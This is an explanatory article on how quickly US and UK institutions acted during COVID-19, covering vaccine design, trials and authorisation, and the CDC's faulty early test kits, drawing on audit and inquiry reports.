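# Where institutions moved fast and where they stalled during COVID-19

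## What counts as fast or slow in a pandemic response

COVID-19, the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, first came to notice in December 2019 as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. By 5 February 2021 the world had counted over 104 million cases and 2.2 million deaths, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress. During this period, governments had to bring vaccines and tests into use, replace lost wages, buy masks and ventilators, pay for research and tell the public what to do. Some of these tasks took days and others took months, and the slow ones had often looked easier.

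In the United States, the speed of the response varied widely in early 2020. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, which developers use to design vaccines and tests, on 11 January. Two days later the American company Moderna had designed a vaccine, as Fortune (2020) reported. It finished a first clinical batch on 7 February, according to the fact-checking outlet Gigafact, and on 24 February it announced in *mRNA-1273 delivered from Company’s cGMP facility in 42 days from sequence selection* (2020) that it had shipped vials for a first human trial. Meanwhile the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, used the same genome to make a diagnostic test. Early in February it sent thousands of faulty kits to 48 public health laboratories. In late February, CDC laboratory officials were still trying to work out what was wrong with them, according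 to BuzzFeed News.

### Four delays

"Fast" and "slow" are too coarse to describe an institution's pandemic response, because each stage of the response has its own delay. Recognition time is the delay between the first signal of trouble and acceptance that someone must act. Decision time runs from that acceptance to a binding decision, such as a law, an order or a signed contract. Delivery time runs from the decision until goods or money reach the people who need them. Correction time is the delay between a mistake and its repair.

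The CDC did well on the first three. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), by the Office of Inspector General at the CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), reconstructs the sequence. The agency began work on a test in mid-January, around the time of the first US diagnosis on 20 January. According to NPR's account in KQED's *CDC Report*, a CDC scientist was running the final checks on 6 February, 26 days after the genome appeared. Judged only up to the point when the kits left Atlanta, the CDC would have ranked among the fast institutions. The delay came in correcting the kits. The HHS Office of Inspector General credits the agency with a viable kit within two months of the genome's publication, which could mean as late as the second week of March.

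Slow delivery of one part of a response can also delay recognition of the threat. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reported that Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but too little coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely, and that officials had halted community testing by March. With few tests, ministers could not tell how far the virus had spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* that limited testing and weak surveillance were among the reasons decision makers failed to recognise the threat.

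### The critical path

Delivery time has a lower limit. Suppose a vaccine trial takes six months and fitting out a factory takes five. If the company waits for the trial result before ordering equipment, the first doses leave after eleven months. If it starts both on the same day, they leave after six. The trial is then the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which sets the shortest possible total time. Spending more to get the factory ready in three months would not get the doses out sooner, because they would still have to wait for the trial.

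Saving those five months puts money at risk, because if the trial fails, the company owns a factory for a product that nobody can use. If the factory costs $200 million and the trial has an even chance of failing, the expected waste is $100 million. A firm on its own might refuse that bet, but a government may consider $100 million small compared with the damage from five more months of a pandemic.

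Vaccine development can take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), partly because developers normally finish one step before starting the next. Operation Warp Speed was the US vaccine programme, a partnership of the health and defence departments announced on 15 May 2020. GAO surveyed the programme's six vaccine companies and found that they were overlapping trial phases and starting large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running. By January 2021, five of the six were manufacturing at commercial scale, though only two had permission to supply the public. The companies also shortened steps that still had to be done in sequence. Officials at one firm said they spent three weeks reviewing data from a mid-stage trial before starting the final one, a review that might normally take six months.

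These measures did not speed up every step. All six companies still gathered safety data from a small group before testing their vaccines on tens of thousands of people. Trials of the two vaccines authorized in December 2020 had followed volunteers for a median of two months to watch for side effects, and a larger budget could not have shortened that period. Once the trials took less time, other things became the bottleneck. Staff at one manufacturing plant told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that suppliers used to ship within one week.

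### Why a week mattered

A few weeks lost to a faulty test kit matter because infections multiply in the meantime. If infections double every *d* days, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. With a doubling time of three days, a government that acts a week later faces about five times as many infections (2^(7/3) ≈ 5).

The three-day doubling time is an assumption, though a well-supported one for Europe in early March 2020. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, fitted growth curves to daily confirmed cases in every European country that had passed 1,000 cases by 27 March. Doubling times ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days and averaged just under three. At those extremes, the formula gives between threefold and ninefold growth over a week's delay. The calculation also assumes that people do not change their behaviour during the week and that confirmed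 cases rise in step with infections. Constant under-reporting does not affect the growth rate, which is the same even if a country finds only one infection in ten throughout. A change in who gets tested can distort the curve, but Pellis and colleagues checked the Italian figures against hospital and intensive care admissions, which doubled every two to three days.

Researchers disagreed at the time about how quickly infections were doubling. *Epidemic interventions* reports that the modelling group at Imperial College London was working with a doubling time of five days, while researchers at Manchester argued for about three. A week's delay multiplies infections by 2.6 if they double every five days and by about 5 if they double every three, a difference large enough to change what a minister thinks can wait a few days. The more familiar basic reproduction number, R0, could not settle the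 dispute. It is the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune, and it contains no unit of time. Pellis and colleagues show that an R0 of 2.2 fits an epidemic that doubles every 7.4 days and, with a shorter interval between infections, one that doubles in under three and a half.

Governments also faced a second delay, between introducing a measure and seeing its effect in case counts. After Britain asked people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March 2020, daily confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for about nine days, rising roughly eightfold, before growth slowed, because people took that long to fall ill, reach hospital and get a result. Italy had gone through the same thing a week earlier. If a government hesitates for a week and then waits to see whether its measure has worked, detected cases grow unchecked for sixteen days, a fortyfold rise if they double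 every three days. At this speed, trying something mild first and reviewing it later is very harmful, though it is sensible in ordinary administration.

There was a respectable argument for delaying restrictions. Older modelling suggested that if a country can sustain them only briefly, starting a little later may flatten the peak more and better protect hospitals. But choosing the right time requires an accurate estimate of how far the epidemic has progressed, which Britain did not have. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that by 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. Advisory restrictions followed on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

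According to the Inquiry, a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority, wrote to the Inquiry that its executive summary had overstated how certain the modelling was. The regulator had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College modeller who gave the evidence, that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown forward by a week. The estimate therefore covers both changes and does not isolate the effect of the lockdown. The regulator did not question the Inquiry's conclusion that the government acted too late.

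### Comparing the cases

Elapsed days give a first rough scale for comparing one task with another.

| Task | Clock starts (2020) | First result (2020) | Days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna vaccine: finished design | 11 January, genome published | 13 January | 2 | Gigafact |
| Moderna vaccine: first trial volunteer | 11 January | 16 March | 65 | Gigafact |
| CDC test: faulty kits sent out | 11 January | Early February | About 4 weeks | BuzzFeed News |
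| CDC test: viable kit | 11 January | By about 11 March | 60 at most | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| UK: mandatory lockdown | 13 March, scale of spread clear | 23 March | 10 | UK Covid-19 Inquiry |
| US vaccination: from launch of Operation Warp Speed | 15 May | 14 December | 213 | GAO |
| US vaccination: from the genome | 11 January | 14 December | 338 | GAO |

How fast a response looks depends on the date from which it is measured. Britain locked down ten days after the scale of the spread was clear and 72 days after the genome was published. The first interval is the time ministers took to decide, while the second also includes the weeks in which they did not know what they were facing. American vaccination looks four months faster when measured from the start of the vaccine programme instead of the arrival of the virus.

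Lockdown dates can mislead because they don't show how far each country's epidemic had progressed. Italy locked down on 9 March, fifteen days before India did on 24 March. But Italy had 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths when it locked down, while India had 434 cases and no deaths, according to figures collected by Pellis and colleagues. Italy's case count was seventeen times as high, a difference of about four doublings, or twelve days of growth at the European rate. India therefore locked down at an earlier stage of its epidemic, although both countries were missing many infections, probably in different proportions.

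Counting days also doesn't account for how much the tasks differ in difficulty. A government can order a lockdown without manufacturing anything. Moderna's two days produced only a vaccine design on a computer, and that design drew on earlier work. Every company in Operation Warp Speed told GAO that past experience with its type of vaccine had helped with steps that developers normally repeat for each new product. A first delivery can also be very small compared with the total needed. Operation Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. It met that date, but the two authorised manufacturers had released 63.7 million doses by the end of the month. Fast work can also produce bad results, as 48 laboratories found in February 2020.

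### Auditors and inquiries

Most of what is known about these delays comes from official bodies that later reviewed the records. In the United States, GAO examines federal programmes at the request of Congress. For its vaccine report, it sent questionnaires to the companies, read their documents, interviewed their staff, and noted where it had to rely on a company's own account. The HHS Office of Inspector General audits and investigates the health department from within. In Britain the National Audit Office examines government spending for Parliament, and the European Court of Auditors does similar work for the European Union.

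Auditors measure a response against a standard, as when the HHS Office of Inspector General judged the CDC's COVID-19 test by the federal rules on internal control. This method probably catches mistakes made in haste more easily than it catches waiting too long, because a faulty test kit leaves emails and laboratory records, while a week of hesitation may leave very little evidence.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has focused more on delay. Its verdict on the four governments of the United Kingdom, in its second report, was "too little, too late". The inquiry is independent and public, and is chaired by Baroness Hallett, a former judge, under terms of reference that Boris Johnson set as prime minister. It divides its work into ten investigations, or modules, and held public hearings between June 2023 and March 2026. Its first five reports covered preparedness (July 2024), political decision-making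 (November 2025), healthcare systems (March 2026), vaccines and treatments (April 2026) and procurement (July 2026). The *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* followed in October 2026, and the seventh report, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, on 19 November 2026.

The Inquiry's last three reports are due in the first half of 2027. They cover children and young people, the impact on society and the economic response, so the Inquiry has not yet published its findings on the schemes that paid people's wages.

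## January to December 2020: designing, trialling and authorising the vaccines

On 8 December 2020, 332 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, Britain began vaccinating the public with a vaccine from the American company Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. Moderna had finished designing a very similar vaccine on 13 January. Trials took up most of the time between those two dates, and the regulators' final reviews took only a few weeks.

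### A few days of design and decades of research

Older vaccines put a killed or weakened germ into the body. An mRNA vaccine instead delivers messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for building proteins inside cells. The strand in the vaccine codes for one of the virus's proteins and is wrapped in droplets of fat that help it enter cells. The cells build the protein, the immune system responds to it, and the strand breaks up within a few days (Osborn, 2025). Ben Osborn, who ran Pfizer's British business in 2020, gave this explanation in a written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on the company's behalf.

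To target a new virus, a developer can keep the chemistry, the fat droplets and most of the production process, and change only the coded sequence. This requires the virus's genome but not a sample of the virus.

Researchers also knew which protein to encode. Coronaviruses enter cells using the spike protein on their surface, which scientists had already studied in the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The spike changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell, and an immune response to the later shape would probably come too late. *Domains and Functions of Spike Protein in SARS-Cov-2* describes two studies, one of the MERS virus and one of a related coronavirus named HKU1, which found that replacing two neighbouring amino acids with another one, proline, keeps the spike in its earlier shape. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues,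 2020) reports that scientists made the same two changes to the new virus's spike within 24 hours of the genome's release. They designed the altered protein on a computer and did not wait for laboratory tests of it. Production for a human trial started within five days.

June Raine told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the science of mRNA vaccines goes back to the late 1970s. Raine was chief executive of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which licenses medicines in Britain. An mRNA influenza vaccine in fat droplets first reached human trials in 2015, according to *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines*, and Pfizer and BioNTech had been working on another since 2018. The University of Oxford, which developed a different type of vaccine with AstraZeneca, had received money for a MERS vaccine in 2018 from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations,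 an international fund.

Moderna also saved time by deciding what to do before the virus's genome was public. Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* recounts that Barney Graham, a scientist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted to know how fast the company and the NIH could respond to a new virus. Moderna's fastest vaccine until then, against Zika, had taken ten months. The company agreed to start a dry run as soon as the genome appeared. Nobody had to establish first that the outbreak in Wuhan would become a pandemic, so recognising the threat and deciding to respond caused almost no delay.

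This head start depended on the virus belonging to a family that researchers had already studied. If it had come from an unfamiliar family, mRNA technology would still have been available, but nobody would have known which protein to copy or how to hold it in shape.

### From 45 volunteers to tens of thousands

The NIH gave the first volunteer Moderna's vaccine on 16 March 2020. The trial enrolled 45 healthy adults in Seattle and Atlanta, who were to have two injections 28 days apart at one of three doses. Doctors started with the two lower doses and moved to the highest only after watching those volunteers for a week. Fewer than half the volunteers had antibodies that could block the virus after one injection, and all did after the second. Three of the 14 people who had a second injection at the highest dose had severe reactions. Moderna continued with the middle dose.

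Pfizer and BioNTech announced their partnership on 17 March and began trials in April. They compared several candidate vaccines, chose one, and ran all three phases of the main trial under a single plan. Phase 1 normally checks safety in a small group, phase 2 tests the dose and immune response in a larger one, and phase 3 measures whether the vaccine prevents disease.

The companies could overlap these phases only up to a point. In slides from August 2020, Moderna (2020) listed the evidence it needed before starting its phase 3 trial. The company needed phase 1 results from after the second injection and a safety report from the committee overseeing its phase 2 trial, though phase 2 did not have to finish. It also needed animal studies showing that the vaccine protected against infection and did not make the disease worse.

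Moderna's phase 3 trial began on 27 July, according to the review *SARS-CoV-2*. Even if all of its roughly 30,000 volunteers had received their first injection that day, their second would have been due on 24 August, and two months of safety follow-up would not have ended before 24 October.

### Why the trials had to wait for infections

In a phase 3 vaccine trial, about half the volunteers get the vaccine and half get a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient. Researchers then wait for people to catch the disease in ordinary life. Efficacy is the proportion of cases that the vaccine prevents:

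efficacy = 1 − (rate of disease among the vaccinated ÷ rate of disease in the placebo group)

By the time the Pfizer vaccine was first authorised, 43,651 people in its trial had received a first injection, split almost equally between vaccine and placebo. The trial ran in the United States, Germany, South Africa, Turkey, Argentina and Brazil. Osborn reports 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, counting from a week after the second injection. Because the groups were almost the same size, efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95%.

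The local infection rate determined how long it took to collect those cases. Suppose one person in 1,000 falls ill each month. A placebo group of 21,800 then produces about 22 cases a month, and it takes more than seven months to reach 162. If four people in 1,000 fall ill each month, it takes less than two months. The trials therefore moved faster as the epidemic got worse. Recruiting more volunteers also speeds up a trial, which is one reason the companies enrolled so many.

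Stopping the trial after fewer cases would have given a faster but less certain answer. The 95% confidence interval for Pfizer's result, the range of efficacy compatible with the data, ran from 90% to 98%. If researchers had stopped at 20 cases, with one in the vaccine group and 19 in the placebo group, the estimate would still have been about 95%, but the interval would have reached down to about 67%.

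On 16 November, the NIH (2020) announced that Moderna's vaccine was safe and prevented symptomatic COVID-19, based on an interim review of the data. *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* reports that its efficacy in phase 3 was 94.1%.

### Reviewing data as they arrived

A regulator normally waits for a company's complete application. In a rolling review, it assesses trial and manufacturing data in batches as they become available. The MHRA aimed to finish its factory inspections and its checks on laboratory data and product quality before the final trial results came in, leaving only those to assess. It authorised the Pfizer vaccine in 58 days, against a usual target of 210.

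The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the usual 210 days start when the company submits its full data, whereas the 58 days cover the whole rolling review, which began in October while the trial was still running. The MHRA's decision would look even faster if measured from the last data package. But much of the time saved came from doing work earlier rather than doing less of it. Raine said the assessors often did more, because they had to go back over the same datasets when new data arrived. The agency's expert groups on COVID-19 met 129 times during the pandemic. Companies that had typically waited three months for a meeting about their development plans could now get one at short notice.

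Other British bodies also worked in parallel with the review. Pfizer sent its data to the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises on who should receive vaccines, on 27 November and presented them on 30 November. The committee issued its recommendations on 2 December, the day the vaccine was authorised. MHRA laboratories, which must test every batch before release, had set up the manufacturers' test methods in advance. The early authorisation would have been much less useful if they had waited for it before learning the tests. From the first authorisation to mid-February, the laboratories released an average of two million doses a week, 22.9 million in all, against a government target of 15 million.

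Raine insisted that the agency had not changed its scientific standards, and Osborn said that Pfizer had skipped no stage of development. Both were defending their own organisations' work. But after hearing the evidence, Baroness Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, found in *Module 4 Chair's Statement* (April 2026) that the vaccines had gone through rigorous trials and regulatory approval before they reached the public.

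### Three authorisations in 19 days

Britain, the United States and the European Union authorised the Pfizer vaccine by different legal routes.

| Authority | Date (2020) | Legal route | Days after Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: MHRA | 2 December | Temporary authorisation under Regulation 174 | 0 |
| United States: Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 11 December | Emergency use authorization | 9 |
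| European Union: European Commission, advised by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) | 21 December | Conditional marketing authorisation | 19 |

Regulation 174 of Britain's Human Medicines Regulations 2012 lets the government temporarily set aside normal licensing to deal with the spread of disease, poison or radiation. The health department, rather than the manufacturer, applied to the MHRA, and a minister took the final decision on expert advice. In October 2020 the government added a rule that let the MHRA attach the kinds of conditions a licence would carry.

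A conditional marketing authorisation is closer to an ordinary licence. The regulator accepts less complete data than usual if the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, it fills an unmet need, and making it available now does more good than waiting for further evidence. The company must then supply the missing data. The authorisation lasts a year, and the regulator can renew it.

Britain gained its lead while EU law still applied there, which it did until 11 pm on 31 December 2020, as counsel told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. A government strategy for the life sciences nevertheless presented the pandemic response as an example of regulatory independence. EU law gave every member state an emergency exception similar to Regulation 174, but *Regulatory policy and pharmaceutical innovation in the United Kingdom after Brexit* points out that the member states chose to wait for a joint decision through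 the EMA. That decision came 19 days after Britain's for the Pfizer vaccine and 30 days after for AstraZeneca's. The EU authorisation of the Pfizer vaccine on 21 December was also valid in Britain, so Regulation 174 gained Britain less than three weeks.

The American and European regulators differed less in speed than these dates suggest. For new COVID-19 vaccines that both authorised, the FDA took a median of 21 days and the EMA 24, according to *Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration*.

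### The American emergency standard and hydroxychloroquine

An emergency use authorization (EUA) is the FDA's temporary permission to use an unapproved medical product in a declared emergency. The legal standard is lower than the one for full approval. The FDA must find it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. Products with very different amounts of evidence can meet the "may be effective" requirement.

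In March 2020 the FDA issued an emergency use authorization for hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs. It allowed doctors to give supplies from the national stockpile to hospital patients who could not join a trial. The supporting evidence came from laboratory experiments and small studies that could not show whether patients had recovered because of the drug. The FDA revoked the authorization in June after concluding that the drugs were unlikely to work against COVID-19 and that their possible benefits no longer outweighed dangers such as disturbed heart rhythms. By then Britain's RECOVERY trial had found that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients.

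In this case the FDA decided quickly but took almost three months to correct its decision. The low standard was easier to defend for a drug given to seriously ill hospital patients than for a vaccine given to millions of healthy people, who have much more to lose from an unexpected side effect.

For vaccines, the FDA asked for far more than the legal minimum. It wanted clear evidence from a large phase 3 trial, and in October 2020 it told developers that it expected a median of at least two months of safety follow-up after the last injection. This meant following at least half the volunteers for two months or more. Late side effects usually appear within about six weeks of vaccination, so two months would be long enough to detect most of the common ones and to see whether protection lasted beyond the first few weeks.

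Britain had similar evidence. When the MHRA authorised the Pfizer vaccine, it had safety data on more than 43,000 trial participants, more than 19,000 of whom were at least two months past their second dose.

### Could regulators have gone faster?

The Moderna vaccine that Americans received in December was the one scientists had designed in January, and people kept dying of COVID-19 while the trials ran. Critics could argue that a trial with 20 cases would have shown that the vaccines worked well, and that the FDA and the EMA could at least have authorised them as quickly as Britain did. Some researchers wanted to deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to avoid waiting for natural infections.

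Moderna's dates show how much time was at stake. Between the finished design on 13 January and the FDA's authorisation on 18 December, 340 days passed:

- 196 days from the design to the start of the phase 3 trial
- 112 days from the start of that trial to the interim result of 16 November
- 32 days from the interim result to authorisation

The FDA would have saved about a month by authorising the vaccine on the day of the interim result. Any larger saving had to come from the trials, especially the six months before phase 3.

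Even that month would have added fewer vaccinations than it seems, because doses were scarce. Osborn describes heavy pressure on Pfizer's vaccine stock up to January 2021, with staff working around the clock. Earlier authorisation would have released the doses already in storage but would not have increased production.

To give more people a first injection with the doses it had, Britain's health department asked the MHRA on 22 December whether people could wait longer than the recommended three weeks for their second. The agency's advisers had limited data on a longer gap for the Pfizer vaccine and drew partly on evidence from AstraZeneca's. They supported an interval of at least 21 days, and on 29 December the advice went to a minister, who accepted it. Not all regulators elsewhere agreed at first, though many later took similar positions. The decision took about a week and rested on thinner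 evidence than the authorisation, but it probably did more to increase the number of people with some protection that winter than cutting a few days from the MHRA's review would have.

The case for waiting rests partly on safety. The trials were large enough to reveal common side effects within two months, but too small to reveal very rare ones, however long the regulator waited. Raine gave the example of a reaction that affects one person in 300,000. A trial with about 21,800 people in the vaccine group has roughly a 7% chance of including even one case. Finding such reactions depends on monitoring people after the vaccine is in use. Pfizer's first reports of inflammation of the heart muscle and of the sac around it came from Israel in the two weeks after 27 December 2020. The company discussed the Israeli cases with the MHRA on 26 April 2021. By March 2022 the official product information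 listed the risk as below one in 10,000.

Rare harms are a weak argument for a longer trial, but a strong one for good monitoring and for compensating the people affected. Hallett found that Britain's Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme did not give enough support. Newswav's *Covid inquiry* reported that she wanted to scrap the rule limiting payments to people who are at least 60% disabled.

The other argument for waiting concerned trust. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* noted public fears that developers were cutting corners and might release a vaccine before anyone had properly assessed it. Hallett found that worries about safety and side effects, and a lack of trust in authority, were central for many people who hesitated. The FDA had already reversed itself on hydroxychloroquine, and a second reversal, over a vaccine meant for the whole population, could have done lasting damage to public trust.

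It is hard to measure how much the extra weeks increased public trust. Britain was the first country to authorise the Pfizer vaccine, and by July 2021 almost 87% of adults in England had taken at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A fast review was evidently compatible with high uptake. But the MHRA had waited for the full trial result and two months of follow-up on thousands of people, so this figure can't show how the public would have responded to a vaccine authorised without that evidence.

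The American and European regulators could have saved one to three weeks by deciding as fast as Britain. Dropping the two-month follow-up would have saved somewhat more time, but there were few doses to give then, and it would have removed the best available answer to people who doubted the vaccines.

### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry credited

Hallett called vaccine development one of the success stories of the pandemic and cited a study estimating that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England among people aged 25 or older by March 2023. She attributed the success partly to decades of global research, Britain's science and clinical research infrastructure, and networks such as the UK Vaccine Network, all of which were in place before 2020. She also credited the response's temporary taskforces, the government's willingness to pay for vaccines that might fail, and the MHRA's new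 ways of working with industry.

Even the MHRA's contribution relied largely on existing procedures. Osborn notes that both rolling review and the Regulation 174 procedure were available when the pandemic began, although the government developed the latter further in 2020. The agency could therefore concentrate on using these procedures quickly.

Hallett does not say how much each factor on her list contributed, and she could not observe how Britain would have done without a taskforce or a rolling review. Moderna's timetable suggests that earlier research mattered most at the start, when it cut the design time to two days, and that overlapping trials and reviews mattered more later. Britain's early trouble with testing had shown that strong science was not enough by itself.

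She warned above all that Britain could lose these capabilities between pandemics. She recommended a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations for developing, buying and making vaccines and treatments. She also wanted regulators to have up-to-date patient data from the whole United Kingdom, so they could detect side effects sooner once a vaccine was in use. The government published its response to her five recommendations on 16 October 2026.

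## January 2020 onward: why testing came late in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain each had a laboratory test for the new coronavirus within weeks of the genome's publication, but neither could test widely as the virus spread in March 2020. In the United States, the only authorised test was faulty, and no other developer had permission to supply a replacement. Britain's test worked, but too few laboratories were ready to run it.

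### How a PCR test works

A swab from an infected person's nose or throat usually holds too little of the virus's genetic material to detect directly, so a PCR (polymerase chain reaction) test copies it. An enzyme first turns the virus's RNA into DNA. Primers, short pieces of DNA that match the virus's genome, attach to either end of a chosen stretch, and another enzyme copies that stretch as a machine heats and cools the sample. Each cycle of heating and cooling roughly doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles turn one copy into about a billion. Another piece of DNA, the probe, gives off light as the copies build up. If the light passes a set level within a set number of cycles, the sample is positive.

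Anyone with the genome can design primers and probes on a computer, which is why several countries had a test in January. But the repeated doubling that lets the test detect small amounts of virus also amplifies contamination, so a few stray molecules of viral sequence in the chemicals produce a false positive. Laboratories therefore check each new kit on a virus-free sample, which should test negative.

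### The CDC's kit

On 7 January the CDC's centre for respiratory diseases asked a laboratory that studied the SARS and MERS viruses to plan a test. The laboratory had two or three scientists, an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000 and no procedures for manufacturing test kits, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. It had to write those procedures as it went along. The influenza laboratory in the same centre produced a flu test every year and already had procedures and experienced staff. The lead scientist on the new test asked for about 20 extra people, mainly from the influenza division, and got about 13, some of them part-time.

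The team also had no sample of the virus, so it needed artificial viral material to check that the kit worked. Outside manufacturers said they could not start making any for at least two weeks, so the team pressed the CDC's own production laboratory to make it at the same time as the primers and probes. The laboratory normally kept the two jobs apart because of the risk of contamination, but it agreed and used separate rooms and machines to reduce the danger. This shortcut could ruin the test, whereas vaccine companies that ran steps in parallel that year mostly risked wasting money if a vaccine failed.

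The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) describes what happened when the test kit reached the FDA and the laboratories.

| Date (2020) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February | CDC submits its complete request for an emergency use authorization (EUA) |
| 4 February | FDA authorises the test |
| 10 February | CDC tells FDA that 10 public health laboratories have problems with one component, N3 |
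| 12 February | The number with N3 problems reaches 26 |
| 15 February | CDC reports problems with a second component, N1, and begins to consider a workaround |
| 21 February | CDC tells FDA that only seven public health laboratories are using the test |
| 24 February | The laboratories' association asks FDA to let some of them use their own tests |
| 26 February | FDA lets laboratories drop N3 if it is the only faulty component |
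| 29 February | FDA lets qualified laboratories start testing before they apply for authorisation |

The CDC had made the kits available to 115 laboratories, including military ones, more than the 48 in BuzzFeed News's account. Each laboratory had to verify its kit before using it on patients, and these checks revealed the fault. The checks protected patients from wrong results but left most states unable to test. Until their kits passed, they had to send samples to the CDC in Atlanta.

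One of the test's four components, N3, was included to detect any virus in the SARS family in case the new one mutated. The CDC's data later showed that leaving it out did not harm the results. Some laboratories waited 16 days for permission to run the test without it.

By 28 February the CDC had sent out working replacements, about seven weeks after the genome appeared and 18 days after it told the FDA of the fault. If American infections were doubling every three days, as European cases did in early March, they grew 64-fold in those 18 days.

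### Contamination, design and missed checks

On 10 February the CDC told the FDA that it suspected a manufacturing problem with its test. The CDC had still not confirmed the cause on 21 February, when the FDA sent an official to inspect its laboratories. Outside contractors could remake contaminated components under the existing authorisation, but a design fault would have forced the CDC to apply again with a new test. The official concluded that the design was sound and that contamination had caused the problem.

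In December 2021 CDC scientists published a different conclusion, that contamination of N1 during manufacturing had caused some false positives and a possible design flaw in N3 had caused others. The N3 probe and one of its primers could apparently stick to each other and produce a signal with no virus present, so even an uncontaminated batch might have failed. The contamination probably came from making viral material and test chemicals side by side, though the inspector general's auditors could say only that nobody had ruled this out.

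Mistakes like these are common in new tests, and quality control is meant to catch them. The HHS Office of Inspector General found about four versions of the quality-control procedure for this kit. The CDC used one to check a small trial batch, put another in its application to the FDA, gave a third to its own compliance office and sent a fourth to the state laboratories. Two incompatible document systems made it hard for staff to tell drafts and outdated versions from current ones. The CDC shipped the kits before the final checks were complete and noticed a discrepancy in the results only afterward.

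Nobody senior was examining the science. The centre's managers asked about timelines, and they told auditors that they trusted the laboratory's scientists because most of the managers were not scientists. On 21 January the CDC moved to an agency-wide emergency response, but its laboratory task force only passed progress updates upwards. The CDC had had a quality manual for its infectious disease laboratories since 2013 but had not set a date for them to adopt it.

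The inspector general says only that these weaknesses may have contributed to the failure. The weaknesses better explain why the CDC released faulty kits than why the kits were faulty. Still, the CDC lost 18 days by not finishing checks that would probably have taken a few more days.

### Why other laboratories could not step in

American hospitals and universities often design tests for use in their own laboratories. The FDA had long claimed authority over these tests but had mostly chosen not to enforce it. On 4 February, the health secretary declared that the emergency justified emergency use authorizations (EUAs) for coronavirus tests, and the FDA now expected a laboratory to obtain one before using its own test on patients. The declaration made it easier for companies to sell test kits, because an EUA requires less evidence than ordinary approval, but harder for hospital laboratories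 to use their own tests, which they could normally have done without permission.

In late February, the FDA learned from laboratories' letters that many did not know they could apply. Applicants had to show that their test worked, which required patient samples or other viral material. Most developers could not easily get any until mid- to late March. In a survey by the HHS Office of Inspector General, 173 of the 226 developers who had tried to get this material said that doing so was at least somewhat challenging. Developers chose whether to respond, so the results may not be representative, but FDA staff also named access to this material as the most common complaint.

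The FDA addressed both obstacles in its policy of 29 February. Once a qualified laboratory had checked its test, it could notify the FDA by email, start testing at once and send its full application within 15 business days. The FDA also accepted fewer patient samples and more "contrived" ones, which developers make by adding material such as inactivated virus to human specimens. Seven laboratories had notified the FDA within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May.

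Critics can fairly ask why the FDA did not do this on 4 February. The slow take-up suggests that many laboratories would not have been ready even if the rules had allowed them to test. But the FDA also decided what counted as adequate evidence, and it could have accepted contrived samples sooner. An earlier policy would probably have helped only the best-equipped laboratories, but even seven of them would have doubled the number of public health laboratories testing on 21 February.

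The FDA extended a similar policy to commercial manufacturers on 16 March, but few used it. One that did found insurers would not pay for a test without an EUA. Most of the early increase in supply came from handing the CDC's design to industry. Once contractors were making it, over a million tests were available in the first week of March and over ten million in the third. By then laboratories were running short of other supplies, and the FDA had to let them use substitutes without asking the agency first.

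### The CDC's account and the FDA's

FDA officials said they had expected the CDC's test to cover the country's early needs, as it had in previous outbreaks. Because the FDA deals with a test's developer rather than the laboratories that use it, they assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing. When they learned from the media that far fewer were, they asked the CDC, and its answer on 21 February surprised them. By their account, testing was delayed because the CDC's test was faulty and the FDA learned of the problem late.

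The CDC's staff described a small team working around the clock under daily pressure from above, without the people or space it had asked for. The agency pointed out that it had produced this test faster than any before it, for a virus it had never seen. On 21 February it also assured the FDA that seven laboratories and its own facilities in Atlanta were meeting national demand. This was weak reassurance, since the CDC was then recommending testing mainly for people with symptoms who had travelled to China or been in contact with a known case, and demand looked small partly because few people qualified.

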